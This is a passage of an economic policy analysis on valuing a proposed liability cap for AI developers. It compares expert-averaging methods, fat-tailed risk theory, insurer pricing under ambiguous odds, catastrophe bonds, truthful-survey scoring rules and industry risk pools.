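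The dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent should also affect the value of a liability cap less than it affects extinction forecasts. A faulty update to a tool with no goals can still shut down hospitals, and a criminal can still use such a tool to attack a power grid. So an expert who dismisses the risk of rogue AI could still reasonably expect several $50 billion disasters.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the question was asked rather than from different beliefs. In a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was about a million times lower when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. A change of that size would reduce a $190 million subsidy to $190. One of the Institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters,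 who are more used to probabilities or had already formed their views, but the tournament had not tested this.

### Averaging the experts

If experts still disagree after debate, an analyst might combine their odds. Suppose four experts give yearly odds of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the $1 trillion disaster. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 360, which makes the cap worth $528 million a year. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the four probabilities and taking the fourth root, is about 1 in 3,200, which makes the cap worth $60 million a year.

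The argument for using the arithmetic mean comes from the definition of expected loss. If each expert has a one-in-four chance of being right, the overall probability of disaster is the average of their four probabilities, and the cap's value is the average of their four valuations. But the most pessimistic expert's valuation accounts for 90% of this average, and excluding it lowers the estimate from $528 million to $70 million.

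The geometric mean gives equal weight to an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low. That makes sense if all four experts are estimating the same number and their errors tend to be multiplicative, as when people guess at a chain of small probabilities. But it also gives extreme sceptics a lot of influence. Adding a fifth expert who says 1 in a trillion cuts the geometric estimate from $60 million to $1.2 million, while the arithmetic estimate falls only to $422 million. If the fifth expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think.

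The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean matters less when the experts' estimates are closer together. If one expert says 10% and another says 20%, the arithmetic mean is 15% and the geometric mean is about 14.1%.

The arithmetic mean seems the better rule for a budget estimate, provided the analyst considers each expert equally likely to be right. Someone who finds $528 million too high should say which expert deserves less weight and why, instead of switching to a formula that reduces the most worried expert's influence. The tournament offers some support for combining forecasts, since the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. However, that test used medians and did not include any event as rare as a catastrophe.

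Analysts should also average the experts' valuations rather than the assumptions behind them. In the earlier example, experts with tail indices of 2, 1 and 0.5 valued the cap at $0.95 million, $30 million and $220 million a year, which average to about $84 million. Averaging their tail indices first and then valuing the cap gives only $16 million, because the cap's value grows so quickly as the tail gets heavier.

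Experience would change the experts' weights very slowly. After ten years without a disaster, the expert who said 1 in 100 per year would lose a little credibility relative to the others, because her odds implied only about a 10% chance of at least one disaster in that time. Reweighting the four experts by how well each had predicted those ten years would lower the arithmetic estimate only from $528 million to $495 million a year.

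## What can be said when no single probability is defensible?

The average of several experts' probability estimates depends on which experts the analyst asks. An analyst who cannot defend any single probability can still estimate the most a public layer would cost and the probability above which a given fee would be too low. Some policy choices also stay the same at any credible probability.

A casino faces risk in the narrow sense, because nobody knows where the roulette ball will land but everyone agrees on the odds. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses "uncertainty" for the harder case in which people must estimate the odds from limited data. Forecasts of AI disasters involve deep uncertainty, which is harder still because informed people cannot agree on a probability distribution, or even on the model that would yield one.

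### Why an expected value can be infinite

Weitzman proved what he called a "dismal theorem", which Pindyck (2010) divides into two parts in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. Suppose damage follows a bell curve of unknown width. An analyst can estimate the width from past observations, but the true width might be larger than the estimate. A careful forecast therefore averages over many curves, including some very wide ones. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls much more slowly under this average than on any single bell curve. More data makes it fall faster, but no finite amount restores the bell curve.

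The other part is how much people value money when they are poor. An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much after a 90% fall in consumption if g is 2 in the formula for the price of risk, (1 − f)^(−g), and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, that value rises faster than their probability falls, so its average over all outcomes is infinite. Taken literally, the model implies that society should give up almost everything it has for a small reduction in the danger.

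Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one gives about a 1 in 22,000 chance of more than 20°C, and the heavy-tailed one gives about 1 in 60. With g at 2, an extra dollar is worth on average 13 times its present value under the thin-tailed distribution and an infinite amount under the heavy-tailed one.

Expected losses in plain dollars can also be infinite, for a simpler reason. If the tail index is 1 or less, a loss ten times larger is at least a tenth as likely. Losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion then add at least as much to the expected loss as losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The same is true of each higher tenfold range, so the total grows without limit.

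Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's theorem needs both a heavy tail and a value of an extra dollar that rises without limit. The second assumption leads to absurd choices, such as paying $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of an impact. Nordhaus also used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate the tail index of real economic disasters, which was about 4.2. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if risk aversion (g) is at least one more than the index. That would require a g of about 5.2, which is higher than economists normally observe. But for the very worst declines the index was about 2.4, so a g of 4 would be enough. A record of wars and commodity crashes is also weak evidence about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

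Pindyck would put a ceiling on the value of an extra dollar, perhaps based on what people will pay to avoid death. With this ceiling, the expected value is finite even if the distribution has a heavy tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

Weitzman's own model puts such a ceiling on the value of an extra dollar. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he replies to his critics that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on how the analyst removed it. With g at 2, valuing a life at 100 times yearly consumption means that an extra dollar can be worth at most 10,000 times its present value. Valuing a life at 1,000 times yearly consumption raises that ceiling to a million. The critics are right that the infinity is no guide to policy, but the result still depends heavily on where the analyst sets the ceiling, which was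 Weitzman's concern.

### What a limit on the promise does

Weitzman accepts that most real decisions avoid the problem because the possible loss is limited. This is true of a public layer with a fixed upper limit, at least when the analyst counts plain dollars. The table uses the earlier assumption of a 1% chance each year that the developer's liability passes $1 billion, and shows the expected yearly cost of covering losses from $10 billion up to various limits.

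| Upper limit of public payments (U) | Tail index 2 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.9 million | $23 million | $137 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 million | $46 million | $569 million |
| $10 trillion | $1 million | $69 million | $1.9 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 million | $92 million | $6.3 billion |
| No limit | $1 million | Infinite | Infinite |

The limit on the government's promise hardly affects its cost when the tail index is 2, but with an index of 0.5 the cost more than triples each time the limit rises tenfold. In practice, an unlimited promise would end when the government could not or would not pay more. Its cost would then depend on a cut-off that Congress had never stated, and Weitzman made the same complaint about climate models. The developer's subsidy is finite in every case, because the cap saves it at most $190 billion per disaster.

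Fair value multiplies each payment by the price of risk, so a dollar limit doesn't by itself make the fair value finite. With g at 4, that price is 10,000 if consumption falls by 90%, and 100 million if it falls by 99%. The fair value stays finite because a government in a collapsed economy would probably not be paying legal claims at all.

### Ranges and worst cases

In the running example, a $1 trillion disaster costs taxpayers the full $90 billion of the public layer. Suppose credible estimates of its annual probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

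Banks have a similar problem when several pricing models fit an unusual option. Cont (2006), in *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments*, proposes keeping the models that match the market prices of commonly traded options, valuing the unusual option under each, and measuring model uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest values. If the values range from $4 to $6, the model uncertainty is $2. For the public layer, the lowest value is $90 billion × 1/100,000, or $0.9 million a year, and the highest is $90 billion × 1/100, or $900 million a year. The range is so wide because there are no market prices to rule out any of the models.

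A government with only a range of probabilities still needs a rule for making decisions. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out conditions under which a person chooses as if she judged each option by its expected result under the least favourable credible odds, then picked the option with the best such result. A government following this rule would value the public layer at $900 million a year, its expected cost at odds of 1 in 100. It would refuse a developer's offer of $500 million a year for the cover, because at those odds it would expect to lose $400 million a year. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the same deal would earn it $410 million a year on average.

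### Excluding deals that are too good

An analyst can also limit the price of the layer by asking what profit a private seller could plausibly make. Investors often judge a deal by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average profit above the return on a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that profit. *Beyond Arbitrage* (Cochrane and Saa-Requejo, 2000) uses this ratio to limit the prices of options that nobody can copy exactly by trading. It rules out prices that would allow a riskless profit, and also prices that would give someone an implausibly high Sharpe ratio, because other investors would compete for such a deal.

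Suppose a seller receives a premium F and pays K with probability p. Ignoring interest, her average profit is F − pK and its standard deviation is K√(p(1 − p)). If her Sharpe ratio cannot exceed h, the premium cannot exceed

pK + hK√(p(1 − p)).

With h at 0.25, this is almost exactly the formula Prime Re proposed for Swiss nuclear cover. In the table, h is 0.5, roughly what American shares have earned over the long run, and K is $90 billion.

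| Chance per year | Expected cost | Highest plausible premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.9 million | $143 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9 million | $459 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $90 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $900 million | $5.4 billion |

The expected costs differ by a factor of 1,000, but the ceilings differ by a factor of only 38. However, the ceilings are high, and the method gives no useful floor. At odds of 1 in 1,000, a developer that got the cover free would have a Sharpe ratio of only 0.03, so even free cover does not look like a good deal by this measure. The method also requires a probability as an input, so it could help identify an outrageously high quote from an insurer but not resolve a disagreement about the odds.

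### Break-even odds

Working backwards from a price avoids having to choose a probability. If the government charges $50 million a year for the public layer and would pay $90 billion in the $1 trillion disaster, the fee covers the expected cost only if the chance of that disaster is below $50 million ÷ $90 billion, or 1 in 1,800 a year. People who put the odds at 1 in 10,000 and at 1 in a million disagree by a factor of 100, but they can agree that the fee is high enough. If taxpayers should receive twice the expected cost for bearing the risk, the break-even point falls to 1 in 3,600.

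Real losses could be of any size, but two probabilities are often enough to judge the fee. If there is at most one disaster a year, the layer never pays more than $90 billion a year, so a $50 million fee is enough if the chance of losses passing $10 billion is below 1 in 1,800. The fee is too low if the chance of losses passing $100 billion is above 1 in 1,800, because the layer pays its full $90 billion on losses that large.

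In the table of tail indices, an index of 2 puts the chance of passing $10 billion at 1 in 10,000, so the fee is enough. An index of 0.5 puts the chance of passing $100 billion at 1 in 1,000, so the fee is too low. With an index of 1, the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and neither test settles whether the fee is enough. The analyst then has to calculate the whole area under the curve, which is $23 million, so the fee is enough in this case too.

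### How insurers price odds they don't trust

Supporters of a cap say insurers charge more when they cannot estimate a risk. Researchers have tested this by asking insurance professionals to price the same risk twice, once with agreed odds and once with disputed odds. Economists call disputed or imprecise odds ambiguous.

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three postal surveys. In one, 463 actuaries priced hypothetical risks, including warranties on 100,000 computers with a part that would cost $100 to repair. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss was $1 per computer. When either every part would fail or none would, the median actuary charged $1.22 if the 1% was well established and $11.11 if it was ambiguous. When failures were independent, ambiguity only raised the median price from $1.05 to $2. A flaw in a widely used AI model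 is more like the case where every part fails together. However, only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version.

Underwriters, who decide what an insurer charges, reacted less strongly. In another of the surveys, underwriters at 43 companies priced $1 million of cover for leaks from an underground chemical tank, where the best estimate of the chance of a leak was 1%.

| What the underwriter knew | Average premium |
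|---|---|
| Agreed odds, known loss | $17,500 |
| Agreed odds, uncertain loss | $24,400 |
| Ambiguous odds, known loss | $27,000 |
| Ambiguous odds, uncertain loss | $32,300 |

The expected loss was $10,000 throughout. Reinsurers showed the same pattern, though only 9% of those contacted replied. In follow-up interviews, they said they would probably cover a risk if experts merely disagreed about its probability, but at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". Developers know far more about their models than insurers do, so insurers could refuse AI cover as well as charge high prices for it.

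*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar experiment, in which 80 people at American insurers priced cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some read that two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage. Others read that both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or that one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, mean premiums for one year were 25% higher for the shared range and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, although earlier work on French actuaries had led Cabantous and colleagues to expect conflicting estimates to raise premiums more.

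The 25% may not show any dislike of ambiguity. Someone who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, which is 25% more than 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they calculated the expected loss at a 1.25% probability as $1,125 instead of $1,250. The median premiums are better evidence of such a dislike because they rose by 50% to 92.5%, more than averaging can explain.

Applying these results to AI involves a lot of guesswork. At odds of 1 in 1,000, the public layer has an expected cost of $90 million a year. A 30% mark-up would make the premium $117 million, while the actuaries' rate of $11.11 per dollar of expected loss would make it $1 billion. The credible odds of an AI disaster differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of four for the odds used in the 2011 experiment.

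These results support the claim that a high quote need not mean a high expected loss. Whether a government could carry the risk more cheaply depends on why insurers charge extra. Kunreuther and colleagues cite the argument that managers fear for their careers if their company fails, which is not a reason for taxpayers to pay more. They also suspect that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers may each add a charge for the same uncertainty. But the odds are no better known when the government takes on the risk. When private insurers avoided covering leaking storage tanks, American states set up funds whose implied premiums were about a tenth of the commercial price. The states might have been avoiding an unnecessary charge or subsidising tank owners, and petrol taxes covered part of the cost.

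### What a thousandfold range can settle

The worst-case rule gives the most alarmed expert a lot of influence. Adding one person who puts the yearly chance at 1 in 10 raises the value of the public layer from $900 million to $9 billion, however many others disagree. A defender can reply that the rule covers only the odds that the decision-maker takes seriously. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set of odds comes from a person's own choices between bets, not from a survey of experts. That is a fair reply, but people would then argue about whose odds to include instead of what the odds are.

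Using the worst-case rule to reject a cap also assumes that only granting one is dangerous. Refusing a cap has a worst case too, perhaps one in which developers abandon systems that would have saved many lives. If a government included that possibility, the rule might favour the cap.

Budget officials usually need a single number, and averaging the four experts' odds from the last section gives about $250 million a year for the public layer. Reporting only that figure would hide the disagreement between people who think the cost is under $1 million and people who think it is $900 million. Weitzman wants economists to tell politicians openly how much such results depend on subjective judgement. An official could do this by saying that the $250 million assumes odds of about 1 in 360, and that a $50 million fee would be enough only if the odds were below 1 in 1,800.

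The range can still settle any question that has the same answer at both ends, though it cannot show whether $50 million is a fair price or whether the developer's subsidy is trivial. At any odds in the range, a fee of $1 billion a year would cover the expected cost of the public layer, and a fee of $500,000 would fall short. Raising the cap from $10 billion to $50 billion would cut taxpayers' cost after a $1 trillion disaster from $90 billion to $50 billion, a saving of 44% whatever the odds.

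Cheap precautions can pass the same test. A testing programme that cost $1 million a year and cut the chance of the disaster by a fifth would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year even at odds of 1 in 100,000, so optimists and pessimists should both want it. If the programme cost $100 million a year, it would be worth the money only if the odds were above 1 in 2,000, so the decision would depend on the probability they disagree about.

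## Could a market or a survey mechanism reveal a price?

A government that knows the odds at which a fee would break even still has to judge whether the true odds are higher or lower. It could leave that judgement to investors, who would lose money by getting it wrong, or pay experts for honest estimates. It could also bill AI developers after a disaster, when it would no longer need a forecast. Investors could probably put a useful price on AI losses that happen every few decades, but their prices would be much harder to interpret for the rarer disasters that matter most for a $10 billion cap.

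### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. An insurer that wants $100 million of cover sets up a separate company, and investors put $100 million into it. The company holds the money as collateral in safe assets such as government debt. The insurer pays the investors a yearly coupon, perhaps $6 million, on top of the interest from those assets. If a disaster meets the contract's conditions, known as the trigger, the insurer receives the collateral and the investors lose it. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

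Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that AI developers issue bonds of this kind. They put the expected loss at 2% of the collateral a year and add a charge for risk of four to six times that amount, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. They think five large labs might each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would cover the coupons on about $350 million of bonds at 14% or $500 million at 10%, so they expect the first bonds to raise an amount in that range.

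Reti and Weil assumed the 2% and based the $10 million on what labs already spend on safety, so neither input comes from evidence about AI disasters. Reti also has a commercial interest in the idea. AI Frontiers, which published it, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk. The bonds would create demand for such measurements.

Even $500 million of coverage would pay only a twentieth of the $10 billion that a developer would owe under the cap, so its price would reflect losses far smaller than those the cap excuses. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still below the cap.

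### What the coupon would measure

If the trigger wipes out all the collateral, the coupon is roughly p × m, where p is the chance of the disaster and m is the price of risk, which bond investors call the multiple. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that the average multiple on property catastrophe bonds was 2.97 in 2025. The insurer Beazley paid multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on bonds against cyberattacks in 2024, and 5.1 to 8.5 on its latest ones. Artemis divides the coupon by the expected loss to get the multiple, so Reti and Weil's coupons imply multiples of 5 to 7.

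A 10% coupon implies a 3.4% chance of disaster at the property multiple and about 0.9% at Beazley's highest multiple. These estimates differ by less than a factor of four, which is small compared with the thousandfold disagreement among experts. A well-designed bond could therefore narrow the dispute about moderately rare AI losses, if investors had some basis for their own estimates.

Trout and colleagues doubt that catastrophe bonds can do much to reveal AI risk, because developers know far more than investors and someone still has to make a costly assessment before the sale. Global Risk Institute's *CAT Bond* explains that investors receive the insurer's own estimates of the chance that a bond will start to lose money, the chance that it will lose everything, and the expected loss. Estimates for hurricanes come from a catastrophe model with a long record, but for AI, investors would have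 to rely on the developer or its auditors.

The multiple also changes for reasons unrelated to the odds. *Catastrophe risk pricing* analysed about 250 bonds and found that prices depended on the type of disaster and the state of the wider capital market, as well as on the expected loss. AI bonds might need an especially high multiple because a disaster that triggered them would probably also push down AI shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, but this would also cost money.

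Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. A failed sale could also mean that investors found the trigger unclear or couldn't check the estimate.

Bond prices are better used to estimate only the multiple m. Louaas and Picard, in *Optimal Nuclear Liability Insurance*, took the odds of French nuclear accidents from engineering studies and used catastrophe bond data to estimate what covering the damage would cost. Someone valuing an AI cap could take m from cyber bonds in the same way, but would still need to get the odds from another source.

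### Which disaster would trigger the bond?

An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude, but AI has few comparable measurements. The closest existing bond may be one that the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged in April 2024, which provides $13.75 million of cover and pays according to how long parts of a major US cloud service are down (Geneva Association, 2026). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger, since a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may have little to do with how much insurers lose.

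Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow fast payment, but the amount paid might not match the damage. Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame but would weaken each company's reason to take care. A court award would be accurate but slow.

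A court award is the most useful bond trigger for valuing a cap, despite the wait for a ruling. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the developer would then have a 30% chance of losing in court, a bond triggered by the disaster would reflect a probability of 1%, while one triggered by an award would reflect 0.3%. The developer's saving from the cap depends on the 0.3% figure.

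A related design, the AI risk bond, would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout, such as a chatbot repeatedly giving confident but false answers. Auditors would rate the developer's safety practices, investors would demand higher returns from developers with poor ratings or vague triggers, and victims would receive the collateral directly. The bond is meant to cover misbehaviour by current systems, so its prices would provide little information about disasters above $10 billion. Prices would also be hard to compare between developers with different triggers.

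The mathematical case for this bond imagines an investor who puts all her money into either a safe asset or the bond. Each dollar becomes r in the safe asset, and either R or nothing in the bond. If p is the chance of the trigger and a measures her dislike of risk, she demands

R = −(1/a) × ln[(exp(−ar) − p) / (1 − p)].

If the safe return is 4% and the chance of the trigger is 2%, an investor with all her money in the bond and a risk aversion of 2 would require a return of 11.7%. With a risk aversion of 4, she would refuse the bond at any coupon. Real investors would be less cautious because they would put only a little of their money into the bond. The more basic limitation is that the formula converts an investor's belief about the probability of the trigger into a price but does not show whether that belief is right.

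### Using a small bond to price the whole layer

No bond issue could cover the $90 billion public layer. In late November 2026, Artemis put the entire catastrophe bond market at $67.6 billion.

Eberl and Jus faced a larger version of this problem with nuclear power. Covering $200 billion of damage at each of the world's 400 or so plants would take $80 trillion. In a scheme later published in *The year of the cat* (2012), they propose that each plant issue a bond of only about $100 million. The government would read the chance of an accident from the coupon, then charge the operator

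fee = chance of an accident × (assumed cost of an accident − size of the bond).

In return, the government would pay for damage above the bond. Operators would issue new bonds every two or three years, so an operator that made its plant safer would soon pay less.

The scheme needs only a small amount of investors' money. However, it treats the coupon as the probability p, when the coupon is p × m, so if m is 5, the fee is five times the expected cost. Eberl and Jus call the fee actuarially fair, but it is closer to fair value.

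The error grows as disasters become rarer, because investors in catastrophe bonds charge a higher multiple of the expected loss for smaller risks. Suppose they require 1.5% a year plus twice the expected loss to hold any AI bond. The table applies the scheme to the public layer, assuming a $100 million bond and a disaster that would use up the whole $90 billion.

| Chance of disaster per year | Coupon | Fee under the scheme | Expected cost above the bond |
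|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5.5% | $4.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | $1.5 billion | $90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.52% | $1.4 billion | $9 million |

The fee hardly changes between odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although the expected cost falls tenfold. A regulator could subtract the 1.5% minimum charge, but the remaining difference in the coupon is only 0.18 percentage points, which a shift in investors' mood could easily hide. For a nuclear reactor with an assumed accident cost of $200 billion, the minimum charge would be about $3 billion a year however safe the reactor was, or 43 cents per kilowatt-hour at 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

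Using a bond's price to value protection against larger losses also requires an assumption about the tail index. The next table leaves out the price of risk and shows what the cap would be worth if the bond's price had implied exactly a 2% yearly chance of losses exceeding $500 million.

| Tail index | Value of the cap per year |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.5 million |
| 1 | $30 million |
| 0.5 | $311 million |

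These estimates differ by a factor of about 650, compared with a factor of seven when the agreed odds are for losses passing $10 billion. A bond of the size Reti and Weil describe would therefore be a poor guide to the cap's value if it covered a developer's first $500 million of losses, but a much better one if it had the same collateral and a $10 billion trigger.

Several small bonds would be better still. If the price of one implied a 1-in-1,000 chance of losses passing $10 billion and the price of another implied a 1-in-10,000 chance of losses passing $100 billion, the expected cost of the public layer would lie between $9 million and $90 million a year. A third bond implying a 1-in-5,000 chance of losses passing $50 billion would narrow the range to between $13 million and $50 million. In practice, the investors' minimum charge would make the probabilities harder to infer from all three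 prices.

A developer would have no reason to issue these bonds, because under the cap it owes nothing above $10 billion. The cap therefore removes demand for the cover whose price would reveal the cap's value. Eberl and Jus expect nuclear operators to be similarly reluctant, and would make the bonds compulsory. The government could also issue the bonds itself, since it would pay for the public layer. Mexico has already sold catastrophe bonds to protect its budget from natural disasters.

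### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout would ask experts instead of investors for the odds. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A public agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

The difficulty is that an expert loses nothing by giving a careless or dishonest answer about an event that may not happen for centuries. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each one. An expert who picks answer k scores

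ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j·ln(z_j / x_j),

where x_k is the share who picked k and y_k is the average share that the experts predicted for it, using a geometric mean. The sum covers every possible answer j, z_j is the expert's own prediction for that answer, and α sets how much the predictions count. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people expected. The second is zero for an expert who predicts every share correctly and negative for anyone else.

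In this example, all the experts make the same predictions.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Share who picked it | Predicted share | First part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 25% | −0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 35% | −0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The 0.51 is ln(0.25/0.15). With α at 1, imperfect predictions lower everyone's score by about 0.04, so an expert who picked 1 in 1,000 scores 0.47.

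Experts can expect a higher score for answering honestly because each expert's opinion is evidence of what others believe. An expert who believes the odds are 1 in 1,000 has presumably seen evidence for it, and some of her colleagues have probably seen the same evidence. She should therefore expect more experts to share her answer than those who disagree with her predict, and answers that are more common than predicted score higher. This holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest too.

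The method doesn't reward accuracy about disasters, because the score depends entirely on what other experts say. Those who picked 1 in 1,000 would earn the same 0.47 if the true odds were 1 in a million. The government could therefore pay experts immediately instead of waiting for a disaster, but the method would not penalize a mistake shared by the whole profession. Experts would also still disagree if they answered honestly. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament stayed far apart after months of debate, and there is little reason to think most of them were lying. Someone would still have to combine the answers, and with those in the table, the arithmetic mean would make the fee about eight times as high as the geometric mean would.

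Developers have a reason to understate the odds. With 100 experts and an arithmetic mean, a developer that answered 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 would cut a fee based on the public layer by about $9 million a year. Trout suggests paying enough for honesty to outweigh the temptation, or leaving out a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine collusion heavily. Leaving out a developer's answer removes its reason to understate the odds, but gives it a reason to exaggerate them to raise its rivals' fees. Having a large majority of independent experts seems more reliable.

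Trout's fee would be more useful for encouraging care than for valuing a cap. It could include the risk of human extinction, which adds nothing to the cap's value. The fee's effect on care would depend heavily on the survey's wording. Trout criticises the fees in the US nuclear indemnity scheme for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reward for running it more safely. One of his sample questions asks for the odds of disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on that answer would have the same flaw, because careful and careless developers using equal computing power would pay the same.

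### Billing the industry afterwards

A retrospective premium is a payment that falls due only after a loss, like US reactor owners' contributions to the nuclear pool. Eberl and Jus point out that members of such a pool don't need to estimate probabilities or damages in advance, because they share the actual cost.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest in proportion to how risky they were. A formula might measure riskiness by computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a developer with $200 billion caused $300 billion of damage, and the formula gave its four rivals weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They would cover the remaining $100 billion by paying $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. These amounts would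 be the same whether the odds of the disaster were 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so people who disagree about those odds could still accept the formula. But the formula's inputs mostly measure size, so a small, reckless lab might owe very little.

Sharing the bill gives developers a reason to watch one another, but it could also make each one less careful with its own models. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the others only after the responsible developer has paid everything it can. A $10 billion cap would rule out that remedy. If Congress kept the cap and made the industry pay the rest, a developer that caused $200 billion of damage would pay $10 billion and its rivals would pay $190 billion. The developer would save as much as it would under the cap alone, but at its rivals' expense instead of the victims'. Friedman's rule also depends on courts finding someone liable.

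Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want AI developers to form and own a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance. A mutual that collects premiums in advance needs some estimate of the odds of a loss, but errors in that estimate matter less than at an ordinary insurer, because if premiums are too high, the surplus still belongs to the members.

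Eberl and Jus warn that the members of a large pool may leave safety to each other, because each bears only a small share of any loss. This should be less of a problem in a pool of five AI developers than in one of 95 reactors. But the smaller pool also spreads losses less widely, and one disaster could damage all its members.

If five developers had $200 billion each, they could barely pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and doing so would bankrupt all five. If the disaster led governments to restrict AI and each company's assets fell to $60 billion, they could pay only $300 billion between them. Trout and colleagues think a catastrophic AI failure could set off a wider market crash. They cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so other companies might be unable to help.

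The government would face the same problem if it paid victims first and recovered the money from the industry, as the US terrorism programme does through surcharges on insurance. If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the public layer's expected cost would be $90 million a year without repayment. That would fall to zero if the industry could always repay, but only to $36 million if there were a 40% chance that the disaster ruined the industry and the government recovered nothing.

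The collateral behind a catastrophe bond avoids this risk because it is already in safe assets when the disaster happens. A government could require developers to set aside part of their contributions in the same way. It would then have to decide how much, which would depend on the odds of a disaster.
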